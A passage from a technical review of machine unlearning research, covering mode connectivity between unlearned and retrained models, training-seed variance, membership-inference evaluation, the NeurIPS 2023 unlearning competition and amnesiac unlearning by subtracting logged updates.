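Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, tested such paths on models that had undergone unlearning. They counted two models as connected only if the loss along the path stayed low on the retain set and high on the forget set. They used three benchmarks for language models, including TOFU, and three classification tasks. For most tests, they ran an unlearning method twice on the same trained model and looked for a path between the two results. Earlier work on mode connectivity looked for paths between models from separate training runs. Here, a different seed changes only the unlearning, so a connection is easier to find.

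The methods for language models included gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set; GradDiff, which also lowers the loss on the retain set; and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget-set answers as responses to avoid. With different seeds, the paths were usually smooth, and on TOFU they were almost perfectly smooth for these three methods.

Cheng and Amiri also varied how they ran the unlearning. Some runs used curriculum learning, which presents the examples in a planned order, and others used a second-order optimizer, which uses the curvature of the loss. They measured how far the forgetting scores along the path rose above the score at its worse end.

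| How the two unlearning runs differed | Mean barrier | Maximum barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only, standard training | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Seed only, both with a curriculum | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Seed only, both with a second-order optimizer | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One with a curriculum, one without | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| One first-order, one second-order | 1.8 | 8.1 |

They conclude that a change of training regime can take unlearning into a different basin, meaning a region of low loss without internal barriers. The pattern is clear, but they set no threshold for how high a barrier must be to separate two basins. In another of their tests, which used a language model with a billion weights and a forget set of 1%, the maximum barrier was 18.1, about twice the highest value in the table. It fell to zero for a model with eight billion weights and a forget set of 10%. Unlearning was poor where there was no barrier,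 so the absence of a barrier can mean that both runs failed in the same way.

Two models in one basin can also behave very differently. Cheng and Amiri applied the unlearning method RMU to a collection of news articles and followed a path on which the scores for reciting the articles, knowing their contents and retaining other knowledge barely changed. On the same path, a privacy score whose best value is zero swung between −100 and +100. Someone who checked only the loss or the recitation score would have had no reason to prefer one point on the path to another.

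They also followed the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one. For much of the way the model behaved like the original, and then it changed quickly. It stopped reproducing the text word for word before it lost the knowledge the text contained, so a model that no longer recites a passage may be only partway to unlearning it.

Averaging several models from one path lowered accuracy on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, from 24.1% to 21.5%. Accuracy before unlearning was 63.7%. This improvement is doubtful because the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. A more useful result is that averaged models recovered less of the forgotten knowledge when Cheng and Amiri trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text.

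### What a straight path reveals about mechanisms

Cheng and Amiri ran the test most directly relevant to unlearning. They drew a straight line between the weights of each unlearned model and those of a retrained one, then scored the models along it. For every method except NPO, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly, even when the unlearned and retrained models were equally useful on other tasks. They infer that most methods work through different internal mechanisms from retraining, while NPO's mechanisms are similar.

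This inference relies on the work of Lubana and colleagues, who call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. To produce dissimilar models, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, and the box's position revealed the class. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while one trained without boxes had to use the picture. They found curved paths of low loss between the two networks but no straight ones, even after rearranging the neurons. They conjecture that if no straight path of low loss joins two models after such a rearrangement, the models' mechanisms differ. They proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments on larger ones.

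The conjecture is that a loss barrier on the straight path between two models implies that they use different mechanisms. Cheng and Amiri instead cite it as a finding that linearly connected models share mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues allow that connected models can have different mechanisms, though they regard this as mostly theoretical. The claim that NPO resembles retraining is therefore weaker than the claim that other methods differ from it.

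Cheng and Amiri's own results also show why a connection between two models is not reliable evidence that they are similar. On the forget set, gradient ascent was smoothly connected to every other method, and they conclude from this that all the methods handle forget-set examples in similar ways. But they also found that NPO and its variant SimNPO differed from each other on forgotten knowledge. If NPO and SimNPO each had the same mechanisms as gradient ascent, they would have the same mechanisms as each other.

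The claim about the other methods also has problems. Cheng and Amiri interpolated the weights without first rearranging the neurons to match, so if a retrained network started from new random weights, the order of its neurons alone could cause a barrier. They also report no comparison between two retrained models. Two runs that differ only in the order of the data can end up with a barrier between them, depending on how early in training they diverge. If two retrained models have a barrier between them, a barrier between a retrained model and an unlearned one is not evidence that unlearning failed.

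Another experiment by Lubana and colleagues is more directly relevant to methods that only continue training on the retain set. They trained networks on images of which 60% contained the telltale box, then on 2,500 clean images. After this further training with a small learning rate, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 90% of the time when the picture belonged to another class. When the box was in a random place, accuracy was only 17.5%. The network did well on clean images (76%), so a test without boxes would have missed the problem. A method that pushed the weights across a loss barrier removed most of the reliance on the box. The experiment concerns a learned habit rather than specific training examples, but it shows that training on clean data can leave earlier learning in place.

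### When the gradient vanishes

A network with more weights than it needs can fit all its training examples exactly. If every example's loss is at its minimum, the loss gradient at the trained weights is zero on both the retain set and the forget set, and multiplying it by an inverse Hessian still gives zero. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that any update built from these gradients leaves the weights unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds.

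A linear model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is enough to show the problem. The retained example has input (1, 0) and correct output 1, and the example to be deleted has input (1, 1) and correct output 3. Training on both gives the weights (1, 2), which fit both examples. The retained loss is zero wherever w₁ = 1, so these weights already minimize it. Retraining from (0, 0) on the retained example alone changes only w₁ and ends at (1, 0). The value w₂ = 2 therefore comes entirely from the deleted example, but the loss gradients for both examples are zero at (1, 2), so they give no direction for removing it.

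Block and colleagues therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the shortest weight vector. Their method uses the gradients of the model's outputs, which do not vanish when the loss does. It allows only weight changes that, to a first approximation, leave the outputs on retained examples unchanged, and looks for the simplest model among the results. In the example, only w₂ may change, and the shortest vector has w₂ = 0, which is the retrained model. Block and colleagues prove that the method is exact for linear models and, if the weight changes are suitably restricted, for networks without non-linear functions. For a non-linear network with two layers, they guarantee only that the new model fits the retain set and has no more active neurons than there are retained examples.

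Choosing the simplest model gives unlearning a single target again, but it may be the wrong one. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. But a deep network trained from random weights may not end at the simplest fit, so a method could reach this target exactly and still not match the distribution of retrained models.

In one experiment, Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve and on false points that all had the value 1.5, and then tried to remove the false ones. After 1,000 epochs of unlearning, the network's largest deviation from the curve was typically 0.84 with their method and 1.58 with continued training on the true points. Gradient ascent on the false points produced a deviation of about 1,700.

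Another experiment used coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. In the retain set each digit had its own colour, while the forget set contained digits in the wrong colour. The original network had to classify by shape, but a network retrained on the retain set classifies by colour, which is easier to learn. Both fit the retain set perfectly. Block and colleagues tested whether unlearning switched the network from shape to colour, with a score of 50% meaning no switch. With 1% of the retain set and five epochs, continued training reached a median of 60% and their method reached 100%. Two methods that combine ascent and descent reached 100% after ten epochs.

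The success of those two methods shows the limits of the theorem, which covers only a single update from weights that fit the data exactly. With the usual classification loss, no finite weights bring the loss to zero, so a small gradient remains and later updates can build on it. Regularization also prevents an exact fit, which is one reason the certificate of Guo and colleagues avoids this problem. Spare weights can also help. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports that larger networks did better in unlearning tests that measure performance. Those tests use only the network's predictions, whereas Block and colleagues are also concerned with what can be learned from the weights.

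### Why some models stay at the old minimum

If the trained weights are close to a minimum but not exactly at it, the outcome of unlearning depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, studied this with linear stability analysis, a standard way to find out whether a system returns to rest after a small push. They considered updates that combine descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. Near the minimum, each example's gradient is approximately its Hessian times the deviation. With a single weight, one update multiplies the deviation by

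1 − η[(1 − α)h_r − αh_f]

where η is the learning rate, α is the emphasis on forgetting, and h_r and h_f are the average curvatures of the loss on the retain set and the forget set. Let both curvatures be 2 and η be 0.1. If α is 0.3, the factor is 0.92 and the weight returns to the old minimum. If α is 0.6, the factor is 1.04, and the deviation grows tenfold in about 59 updates.

With many weights and small batches, chance also plays a part. Each batch has its own Hessian, and the differences between batches can drive the weights away even when the average update would bring them back. This is less likely if the examples are coherent, meaning that their losses curve in similar directions. If the retained and deleted examples curve in the same directions, ascent on one set largely cancels descent on the other. Chang and Khanna prove that the weights leave the old minimum if

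λ ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f√(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r√(n_f/B − 1)])

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian averaged over both sets, σ measures coherence, n_r and n_f are the sizes of the two sets, and B is the batch size. Leaving is easier with sharper curvature, a higher learning rate and smaller batches, and harder with more coherence. In simulations with 50 examples in each set, the boundary between staying and leaving was close to the prediction.

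From this they derive the surprising claim that memorized examples are easier to forget. If a network has learned a pattern common to all the examples, their losses curve in similar directions and hold the weights in place, but if it has memorized random details, the directions have little in common. The supporting theorem is weaker than the claim because it compares only upper bounds on coherence, and a lower upper bound does not prove that the coherence itself is lower. The bounds also differ by at most a factor of two between purely random and purely regular data.

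Chang and Khanna found some experimental support. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of added noise, assuming that more noise leads to more memorization, and then tried to remove 10% of the images. After 250 updates, the average loss on the forget set was 0.18 at the lowest noise level, 0.17 at the middle one and 1.14 at the highest. Only the highest level stands out, and the results varied widely between runs.

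Leaving the old minimum is also a different goal from matching a retrained model. After 450 updates at the highest noise level, the loss on the forget set was 5.6, while a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. The stability condition doesn't specify the loss that a retrained network would have on the same images. The difference between the two goals may also explain an apparent conflict with earlier work, since Cheng and Amiri list highly memorized examples among those that other researchers found hard to unlearn. The original network does much better on such examples than a retrained one would, so even if the weights are easy to dislodge, the model has to change more to match the retrained one and has more chances to go wrong.

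## Two copies of one network trained in different random orders

A loss barrier between an unlearned model and a retrained one means little unless we know whether two retrained models also have a barrier between them. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) looked for such barriers after ordinary training, with no data deleted. They copied a network partway through training and finished training the copies, varying only the order of the examples and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops).

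### Splitting a training run in two

Frankle and colleagues call their experiment instability analysis. It has four steps:

1. Train a network from random initial weights for k updates.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and augmentation.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two finished sets of weights.

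The instability is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two finished networks. If both networks misclassify 8% of the test images and the worst point on the line misclassifies 50%, the instability is 42 percentage points. The researchers counted a network as stable if its instability was below 2 points, and they averaged instability over nine combinations of initial weights and data order.

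They first split the networks at k = 0, so the copies shared their initial weights but none of the randomness in training. For LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the error on the line between the two trained copies rose by less than one point. For all the larger networks, it rose to the level of random guessing, even though the networks at both ends were well trained.

Later splits gave lower barriers. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became stable after 2,000 updates, or 3% of its training, and VGG-16 after 1,000 updates, or 1.5%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 took 20% of its training and Inception-v3 took 16%. These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any split point tested.

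The instability depends on the state of the network at the split, not on how much training remains. Frankle and colleagues tested this because copies that split later also have less time to drift apart. They gave ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length training run after the split, however late it came, and restarted the learning rate schedule. The instability was the same as before.

ResNet-20 trained on batches of 128 images, so one pass through CIFAR-10 took about 390 updates. By the time the network became stable, at update 2,000, it had trained on every image about five times. A deleted example has therefore already affected the weights before the region where training will end is determined.

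Retraining without the deleted example repeats this early period, and with a new data order it will usually end in a different region of the loss surface. Retraining on all the data in a new order would do the same. Two networks retrained in different orders will therefore usually have a loss barrier between them, and a barrier between the original network and a retrained one is not evidence that the deleted example mattered.

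### A push on a single weight

An owner could try to avoid this by retraining with the original seed and leaving out only the deleted example. The data order would then stay almost the same, with only one batch per epoch changed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how large a change has to be to make training diverge. They also copied a network during training, but gave both copies exactly the same data order, augmentation and hardware behaviour from then on. The only difference was a small change to one copy's weights when they split.

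They made this change either by adding random numbers to the weights or by adding the gradient of a randomly drawn batch. The second method is like an extra training step, which is close to what happens when the data change. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a gradient change of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights was enough to cause a large barrier at the end of training, and so was changing a single weight.

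The sensitive period was short. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. The drop at 0.5% came earlier than the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for the same kind of network, but a single change to the weights is also milder than a new data order for the rest of training.

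The first epoch takes up about 0.6% of a training run as long as the one Frankle and colleagues used for ResNet-20. Most examples therefore first appear within the sensitive period, and leaving one out would probably change where training ends, even with the seed fixed.

Neuron order does not seem to explain these barriers. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, and the barriers did not shrink. A better matching method might reduce them, but the one they used does lower barriers between networks with different initial weights. The signals in the copies' later layers also differed, which suggests the copies had learned different functions.

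Larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises slowly) made the networks more stable. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up helped more than either alone but did not remove the barriers at the start of training. The comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather is limited, because small differences grow exponentially in simple models of such systems, while neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially here.

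Networks that start from pre-trained weights are far more stable, but more pre-training does not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT that had been pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. They also found that longer pre-training could reduce stability in OLMo, a larger language model. An owner who wants to delete fine-tuning data therefore can't assume that two runs will produce similar networks because they start from the same pre-trained weights.

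### Hardware noise and single bits

Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, and because computers round after every addition, the totals differ slightly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports one test in which this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. The cause was cuDNN, a library of fast routines for neural networks, which also has a deterministic mode that is about 15% slower.

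Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source of randomness contributes. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying that source and fixing the others. In another 100 runs, they fixed every source and changed only one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
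|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Each source of randomness produces almost the same amount of variation, and combining them adds hardly any more. Training amplifies any difference, however small, to about the same final size. In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Training ended with two different networks, both about 90% accurate.

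The effect depends on the loss surface. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, whose loss is convex, training followed almost exactly the same course and no test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer brought the variation back. Randomness and non-convexity are therefore partly linked as obstacles to unlearning.

One of their results seems to contradict Frankle and colleagues. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the choices differed from the start, although by Frankle and colleagues' measure, a network of this kind should already be stable 10% of the way through training.

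The two groups measured different things. If there is no loss barrier between two networks, they are in the same region of low loss, but they can still classify individual images differently. Training determines the region early but keeps changing individual predictions for much longer. Being in the same region as a retrained model is therefore too weak a standard for unlearning.

### Steady averages and unsteady examples

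Two networks might be equally good even if they disagree on a tenth of all images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) studied this by training a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the most accurate run beat the least accurate by 1.4 points.

Most of this spread came from the limited size of the test set. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs that scored best on one half. On the other half, these runs scored only 0.02 points above average.

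The explanation is that the networks made nearly independent errors. One test image, for instance, was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0%, of the networks should get both right, and 21.8% did. Each image then acts like a biased coin that every training run tosses afresh. If e is the share of runs that misclassify an image and n is the number of images, the variance of the accuracy is

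(sum of e(1 − e) over all images) / n²

An image that every run gets right adds nothing to the sum, while one that half of the runs get wrong adds 0.25. For the CIFAR-10 test set, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 in the actual runs. From this small excess, Jordan estimated that the accuracy of these networks on an unlimited supply of new images would vary by only about 0.03 points.

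The same formula shows why seeds matter so much for unlearning. A retrained network has not trained on the forget set, so the formula should also apply to forget images that resemble the test images. With 100 forget images instead of 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is ten times as large, or about 1.5 points. The forget-set accuracies of two retrained networks would then typically differ by about 2 points, so a 2-point gap between an unlearned network and one retrained network could be due entirely to the seed.

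The average across retrained networks doesn't help determine whether an unlearned network has forgotten a single person's record. If 60% of networks retrained without a photograph classify it correctly, neither a correct nor an incorrect answer from one unlearned network shows whether it still contains traces of the photograph.

Jordan also found cases in which seeds make a real difference to quality. When he fine-tuned the large version of BERT on a small data set, the true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The variation was also larger when the test images differed in kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. The short 4-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 varied by 0.52 points. He also confirmed the finding about single-bit changes, but reported that it depends on how long the network is trained.

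### One trained model is one draw

Researchers usually test an unlearning method by training one model, applying the method to it several times with different seeds, and averaging the results. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can mislead because every unlearning run starts from the same trained model. If that model is unusual, repeating the unlearning cannot reveal it.

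Suppose a researcher trains I models and runs the unlearning method J times on each. The measure of success is a number such as accuracy on the forget set. Its average over all the runs has the variance

(training variance)/I + (unlearning variance)/(I × J)

The unlearning variance is the spread among runs that start from the same trained model. The training variance is the spread between trained models, after averaging over each model's unlearning runs. If the training variance is 4 and the unlearning variance is 1, the average result from one trained model with ten unlearning runs has a variance of 4/1 + 1/10 = 4.1. With ten trained models and one unlearning run each, the variance is 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.5. Both plans use ten unlearning runs, but repeating the unlearning on a single trained model can never bring the variance below 4.

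Training costs much more than unlearning, so it can still be worth running the method more than once on each model. For a fixed amount of computation, the best number of unlearning runs per model is about

√((unlearning variance / training variance) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning))

With the same variances and a training run that takes 100 times as much compute as an unlearning run, this gives √(0.25 × 100) = 5.

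Lanyon and colleagues estimated the two variances by training 75 networks for each data set and deletion task and running each unlearning method ten times on every network. The table shows their results for deleting a whole class of images, averaged over several classes and two data sets. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set. UNSIR damages the model's knowledge of the class and then repairs its knowledge of the other classes. On the forget set, Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a network with random weights, and Random Labels trains it on wrong labels.

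| Method | Training variance of forget accuracy | Unlearning variance of forget accuracy | Trained models needed for a 95% interval 2 points wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 455 | 0 | 1,749 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 184 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 12 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

SSD involves no random choices, so its unlearning variance is zero, and researchers had tested it with a single run. But the variance between trained models is 455, which is a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. These figures varied widely from class to class. Lanyon and colleagues obtained them after correcting the code but keeping the old settings, which may partly explain the large spread. With the original code, the training variance was only 0.12.

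The number of training seeds needed also depends on what the researcher measures. For accuracy on the retain set, both variances were below 0.2 for UNSIR, Bad Teacher and Random Labels, so a handful of models would have been enough. Repeated training can also be quick. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on TOFU in about ten minutes, so using several training seeds is practical if the pre-trained model stays the same.

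The formula gives only the precision of an average. Two methods can have the same average but different spreads, and checking for this requires a test that compares distributions.

### Looking for traces of the forget set

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. It works because a network usually has a lower loss on examples it has trained on. To test an unlearned model, a researcher collects its losses on the forget set and on an equal number of images the model has never trained on, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

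On CIFAR-100, the version of this test that Cadet and colleagues used was right 73% of the time for the original ResNet-18 and 49% of the time for the retrained one. The test is weak because it applies one rule to all images, even though a low loss can mean either that the network trained on an image or only that the image is easy.

Even on retrained networks, the test picked out 10% of the forget images under all ten seeds. If the classifier had been guessing afresh for every network, the share would have been about 0.1%, so the test was responding to lasting features of certain images. The share picked out under at least five seeds was 59.6% in one set of results and 65.2% in another, close to the 62% that guessing would give. Cadet and colleagues also found forget images that the test picked out under every seed for 13 of the 18 unlearning methods. They describe these images as difficult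 to forget, but the test might pick out some of them after retraining too.

The unlearning likelihood-ratio attack, or U-LiRA, avoids this problem by judging each example separately. The attacker needs many models that trained on the example and then unlearned it, and many that never trained on it. Each group's outputs on that example form a distribution, and the attacker checks which of the two makes the tested model's output more probable.

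Suppose the confidence score for one photograph averages 1 in models that never trained on it and 3 in models that unlearned it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If both distributions are normal, a score of 2.8 is about five times as probable for an unlearned model, so the attacker would conclude that the photograph was in the training data. For an easier photograph, both averages might be 3, and the attacker would learn nothing from the same score.

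This test, U-LiRA, takes the randomness of training into account, but it requires a lot of computation. Cadet and colleagues trained 64 networks on different samples of the data and removed ten random forget sets from each. For every method, they also ran 32 searches for good settings, each with 200 trials.

### The NeurIPS competition

The first unlearning competition, held in late 2023 at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, used a similar comparison in its scoring and attracted 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results. The task was to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a ResNet-18 that estimates age from pictures of faces. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and no person had photographs in both the forget set and the retain set. A method could take no more than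 about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

For each entry, the organizers produced 512 unlearned models and compared them with 512 retrained ones. For each forget image, they recorded each model's confidence in the correct answer and looked for the rule that best separated the two groups. Some rules used one threshold, while others used two, which can detect that one group's scores are more tightly bunched even if the averages are equal.

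A rule can make two kinds of mistake. Let a be the share of retrained models that it labels as unlearned, and b the share of unlearned models that it labels as retrained. Leaving out the small allowance δ, the estimate for that image is

ε = the larger of ln((1 − a)/b) and ln((1 − b)/a)

This is the same ε as in the certificate of Guo and colleagues, but measured instead of proved. If the rule does no better than guessing, a and b are both 0.5 and ε is 0. If both are 0.1, ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. The estimate covers only the rules that were tried, and a better rule might reveal a larger difference.

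Each image received points, which halved with every 0.5 increase in ε. The organizers averaged the points over the forget set and reduced the score if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones on the retain or test set.

To save computation, they made all 512 unlearned models from a single original model. Lanyon and colleagues criticize this practice, and it distorted one result. In a later evaluation, Triantafillou and colleagues ran up to 20 rounds, each with 1,024 newly trained original models and 1,024 newly retrained ones. They found that using a single starting model had made the method of a team called Fanchuan look worse than it was. The method adds no noise of its own, so it probably cannot produce the full range of results that retraining gives from one starting model. With a new starting model each time, the ordinary randomness of training supplied that range.

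The experiments of Triantafillou and colleagues used single training seeds in the competition but not in the later evaluation, although Lanyon and colleagues write that the experiments used single seeds. The different ways of reusing models gave similar scores and the same ranking, except for the single-model shortcut, so a careful evaluation doesn't have to train every model from scratch.

Several leading entries scored higher than established methods, but their designers could tune them using the competition's score. The method with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the network's weights before retraining it, and it lost more points for reduced accuracy than any other method.

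The results also cast doubt on the most common measure in the field, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. Methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. A model can be too confident on some images and not confident enough on others, and these errors can cancel out in the average.

### Eighteen methods from ten starting points

Cadet and colleagues tested seven of the competition's top methods and eleven others on nine combinations of data and network, drawn from five image collections and two types of network, ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer TinyViT. For each combination, they trained original and retrained networks from ten sets of initial weights. They used 300 trials to find good settings for each method, then ran it with the best settings once from each of the ten original networks. Including further tests,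 the study involved more than 100,000 models.

Using ten starting points accounts for variation between training runs, which a single model would not reveal. But the forget set was the same random 10% of the training images in all ten runs, so the results do not show how much the choice of forget set matters. The search for settings also favored those that brought accuracy closer to that of the retrained networks, but an owner who already had such networks would not need to unlearn.

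Masked Small Gradients, second in the competition, had the best overall results. It combines gradient descent on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set, resets the weights with the smallest gradients, and then trains on the retain set. Convolution Transpose, which placed fifth, flips the grids of weights in the image-processing layers and then trains on the retain set. It did almost as well and was on average 10.6 times as fast as retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues had left it out because they could not reproduce it. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose also withstood the U-LiRA attack on CIFAR-10.

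Some older methods did badly. Gradient ascent was in the worst group for accuracy in seven of the nine combinations. A method based on influence functions failed to produce ten usable models in six of the nine, which fits the poor record of influence estimates in deep networks.

The figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 show why no single test is enough.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set | Accuracy of the membership test |
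|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 56% | 73% |
| Retrained | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Further training on the retain set | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Convolution Transpose | 53% | 53% | 49% |
| Masked Small Gradients | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Gradient ascent | 33% | 24% | 55% |

Masked Small Gradients passed the membership test perfectly, but its accuracy was 17 points below the retrained network's on both sets of images. The test compares forget images with unfamiliar images, so a method can pass by making the network equally bad at both. This was the method's worst accuracy result among the nine combinations, but it shows that a network can pass the test without resembling a retrained one.

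Cadet and colleagues also measured the distance between the weights of unlearned and retrained networks and found that no method consistently produced weights close to those of the retrained network. The original and retrained networks had the same initial weights, but experiments by Frankle and colleagues suggest that this is not enough to make two runs end with similar weights. We would therefore expect a large distance even if unlearning had worked.

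Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an approximate method is pointless if testing it takes more computation than retraining. An owner could reduce the computation per deletion by testing a method once and then using it for many deletions, but only if good results carry over to new data and new networks. The evidence that they do is mixed. When the organizers applied the competition's methods to a collection of handwritten characters with little new tuning, only some still beat the established methods. Cadet and colleagues tried the competition's winner in nine combinations, and it was in the best group for accuracy in only six and for the membership test in five.

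## Subtracting the recorded updates of the deleted example

Most of the methods in these comparisons work from the finished weights alone. An owner who kept a log of training can try something more direct. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed saving the change that each batch makes to the weights, along with a list of the examples in the batch. To delete an example, the owner subtracts the saved updates of every batch that contained it:

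new weights = final weights − (sum of the updates from those batches)

Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the recorded updates from every batch that contained the deleted example. The final weights are the initial weights plus all the updates, so the subtraction leaves the initial weights plus the updates from the other batches. It also removes what the other examples in the affected batches contributed.

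### What the log can remove

Graves and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18. Before deletion, a membership inference attack identified 97% of a chosen set of CIFAR-100 images as training data. Right after the subtraction, it identified none. Further training on the remaining images instead took three epochs to reach zero. Zero may be too low, since the attack would probably have flagged some of these images even in a network retrained without them.

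They also deleted the digit 3 from a network trained on MNIST, then used model inversion, an attack that searches for an input the network strongly assigns to a given class. The resulting images were dark and jumbled but still vaguely resembled a 3 until the network had trained further without that digit.

Subtracting the updates from up to 1% of the batches left accuracy close to its original level, but subtracting more made it fall quickly. Deleting a class from CIFAR-100 affected about 6% of the batches, and the network needed more training to recover. The 1% limit is tight because it applies to batches rather than examples. With 50,000 images in batches of 256, one image appears in about 0.5% of the batches, but 500 random images (1% of the data) would appear in about 92%.

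The log is also large, since every saved update is as big as the model. ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights take up about 45 megabytes, so a log of 35,000 updates would need about 1.6 terabytes. Graves and colleagues argue that this storage usually costs less than retraining. An owner who expects deletion requests for only part of the data can save only the updates from batches that contain that data.

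### Why the recorded update is the wrong correction

Graves and colleagues themselves point out that the result is not a retrained model, because the later updates still depend on the deleted batch.

A model with one weight and a convex loss shows how large the error can be. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The example to be deleted has the loss (w − 4)²/2, and the step on it moves the weight to 2. A retained example has the loss (w − 1)²/2. Its gradient at 2 is 1, so the next step moves the weight back to 1.5.

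Without the deleted example, the step on the retained one would have moved the weight from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting the recorded update of 2 from the trained weight of 1.5 gives −0.5, which is 1 away from the correct value. The trained weight was also 1 away, so the subtraction brought it no closer. The correct amount to subtract is 1, because the step on the retained example had already undone half of the deleted example's update: 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.

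More training makes subtracting the recorded update even less accurate. Each further step on the retained example halves the difference between the two runs. After ten such steps in total, the original run is at 1.001 and the run without the deleted example is at 0.999. The recorded update is still 2, so subtracting it would move the original run's weight to about −1.

### How later steps change an early difference

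The same reasoning applies to a model with many weights. Let d(t) be the difference between the weights of two runs after t updates, where only one run used the deleted example. When both runs then train on the same batch, their gradients differ by roughly the batch's Hessian H times d(t). The difference after the update is therefore

d(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) × d(t)

where η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In a direction where the curvature is h, the update multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, the possible outcomes vary enormously:

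| Curvature | Factor per update | Size of the difference after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.00001 times the original |
| 0 | 1 | Unchanged |
| −2 | 1.2 | About 9,100 times the original |
| 25 | −1.5 | About 640 million times the original |

Subtracting the recorded update is the right correction only in directions where the loss has no curvature. In deep networks the loss is almost flat in many directions, so subtraction may be nearly right in most directions and badly wrong in the few where the loss curves sharply.

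In strongly convex training, the curvature in every direction stays above some positive limit. If the learning rate is small enough, all the factors are below 1, and the effect of an early update shrinks towards zero. This shrinking isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because the curvature can be negative, which makes differences grow. The curvature also changes as the weights move, so the factors vary from one update to the next.

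The rule also holds only while the two runs are close together, because it uses the same Hessian for both. Kwok and colleagues derived the same factor, but the copied networks in their study did not separate at the exponential rate it predicts for negative curvature. The rule predicts small differences over short stretches of training well, but it does not reliably predict where two runs end up once they have separated.

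### Unrolling the training run

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, used this kind of approximation to work out which part of an example's effect is easy to remove. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent. They expressed the weights after t updates in terms of the initial weights:

w(t) ≈ w(0) − η × (sum of all batch gradients at w(0)) + (sum of correction terms)

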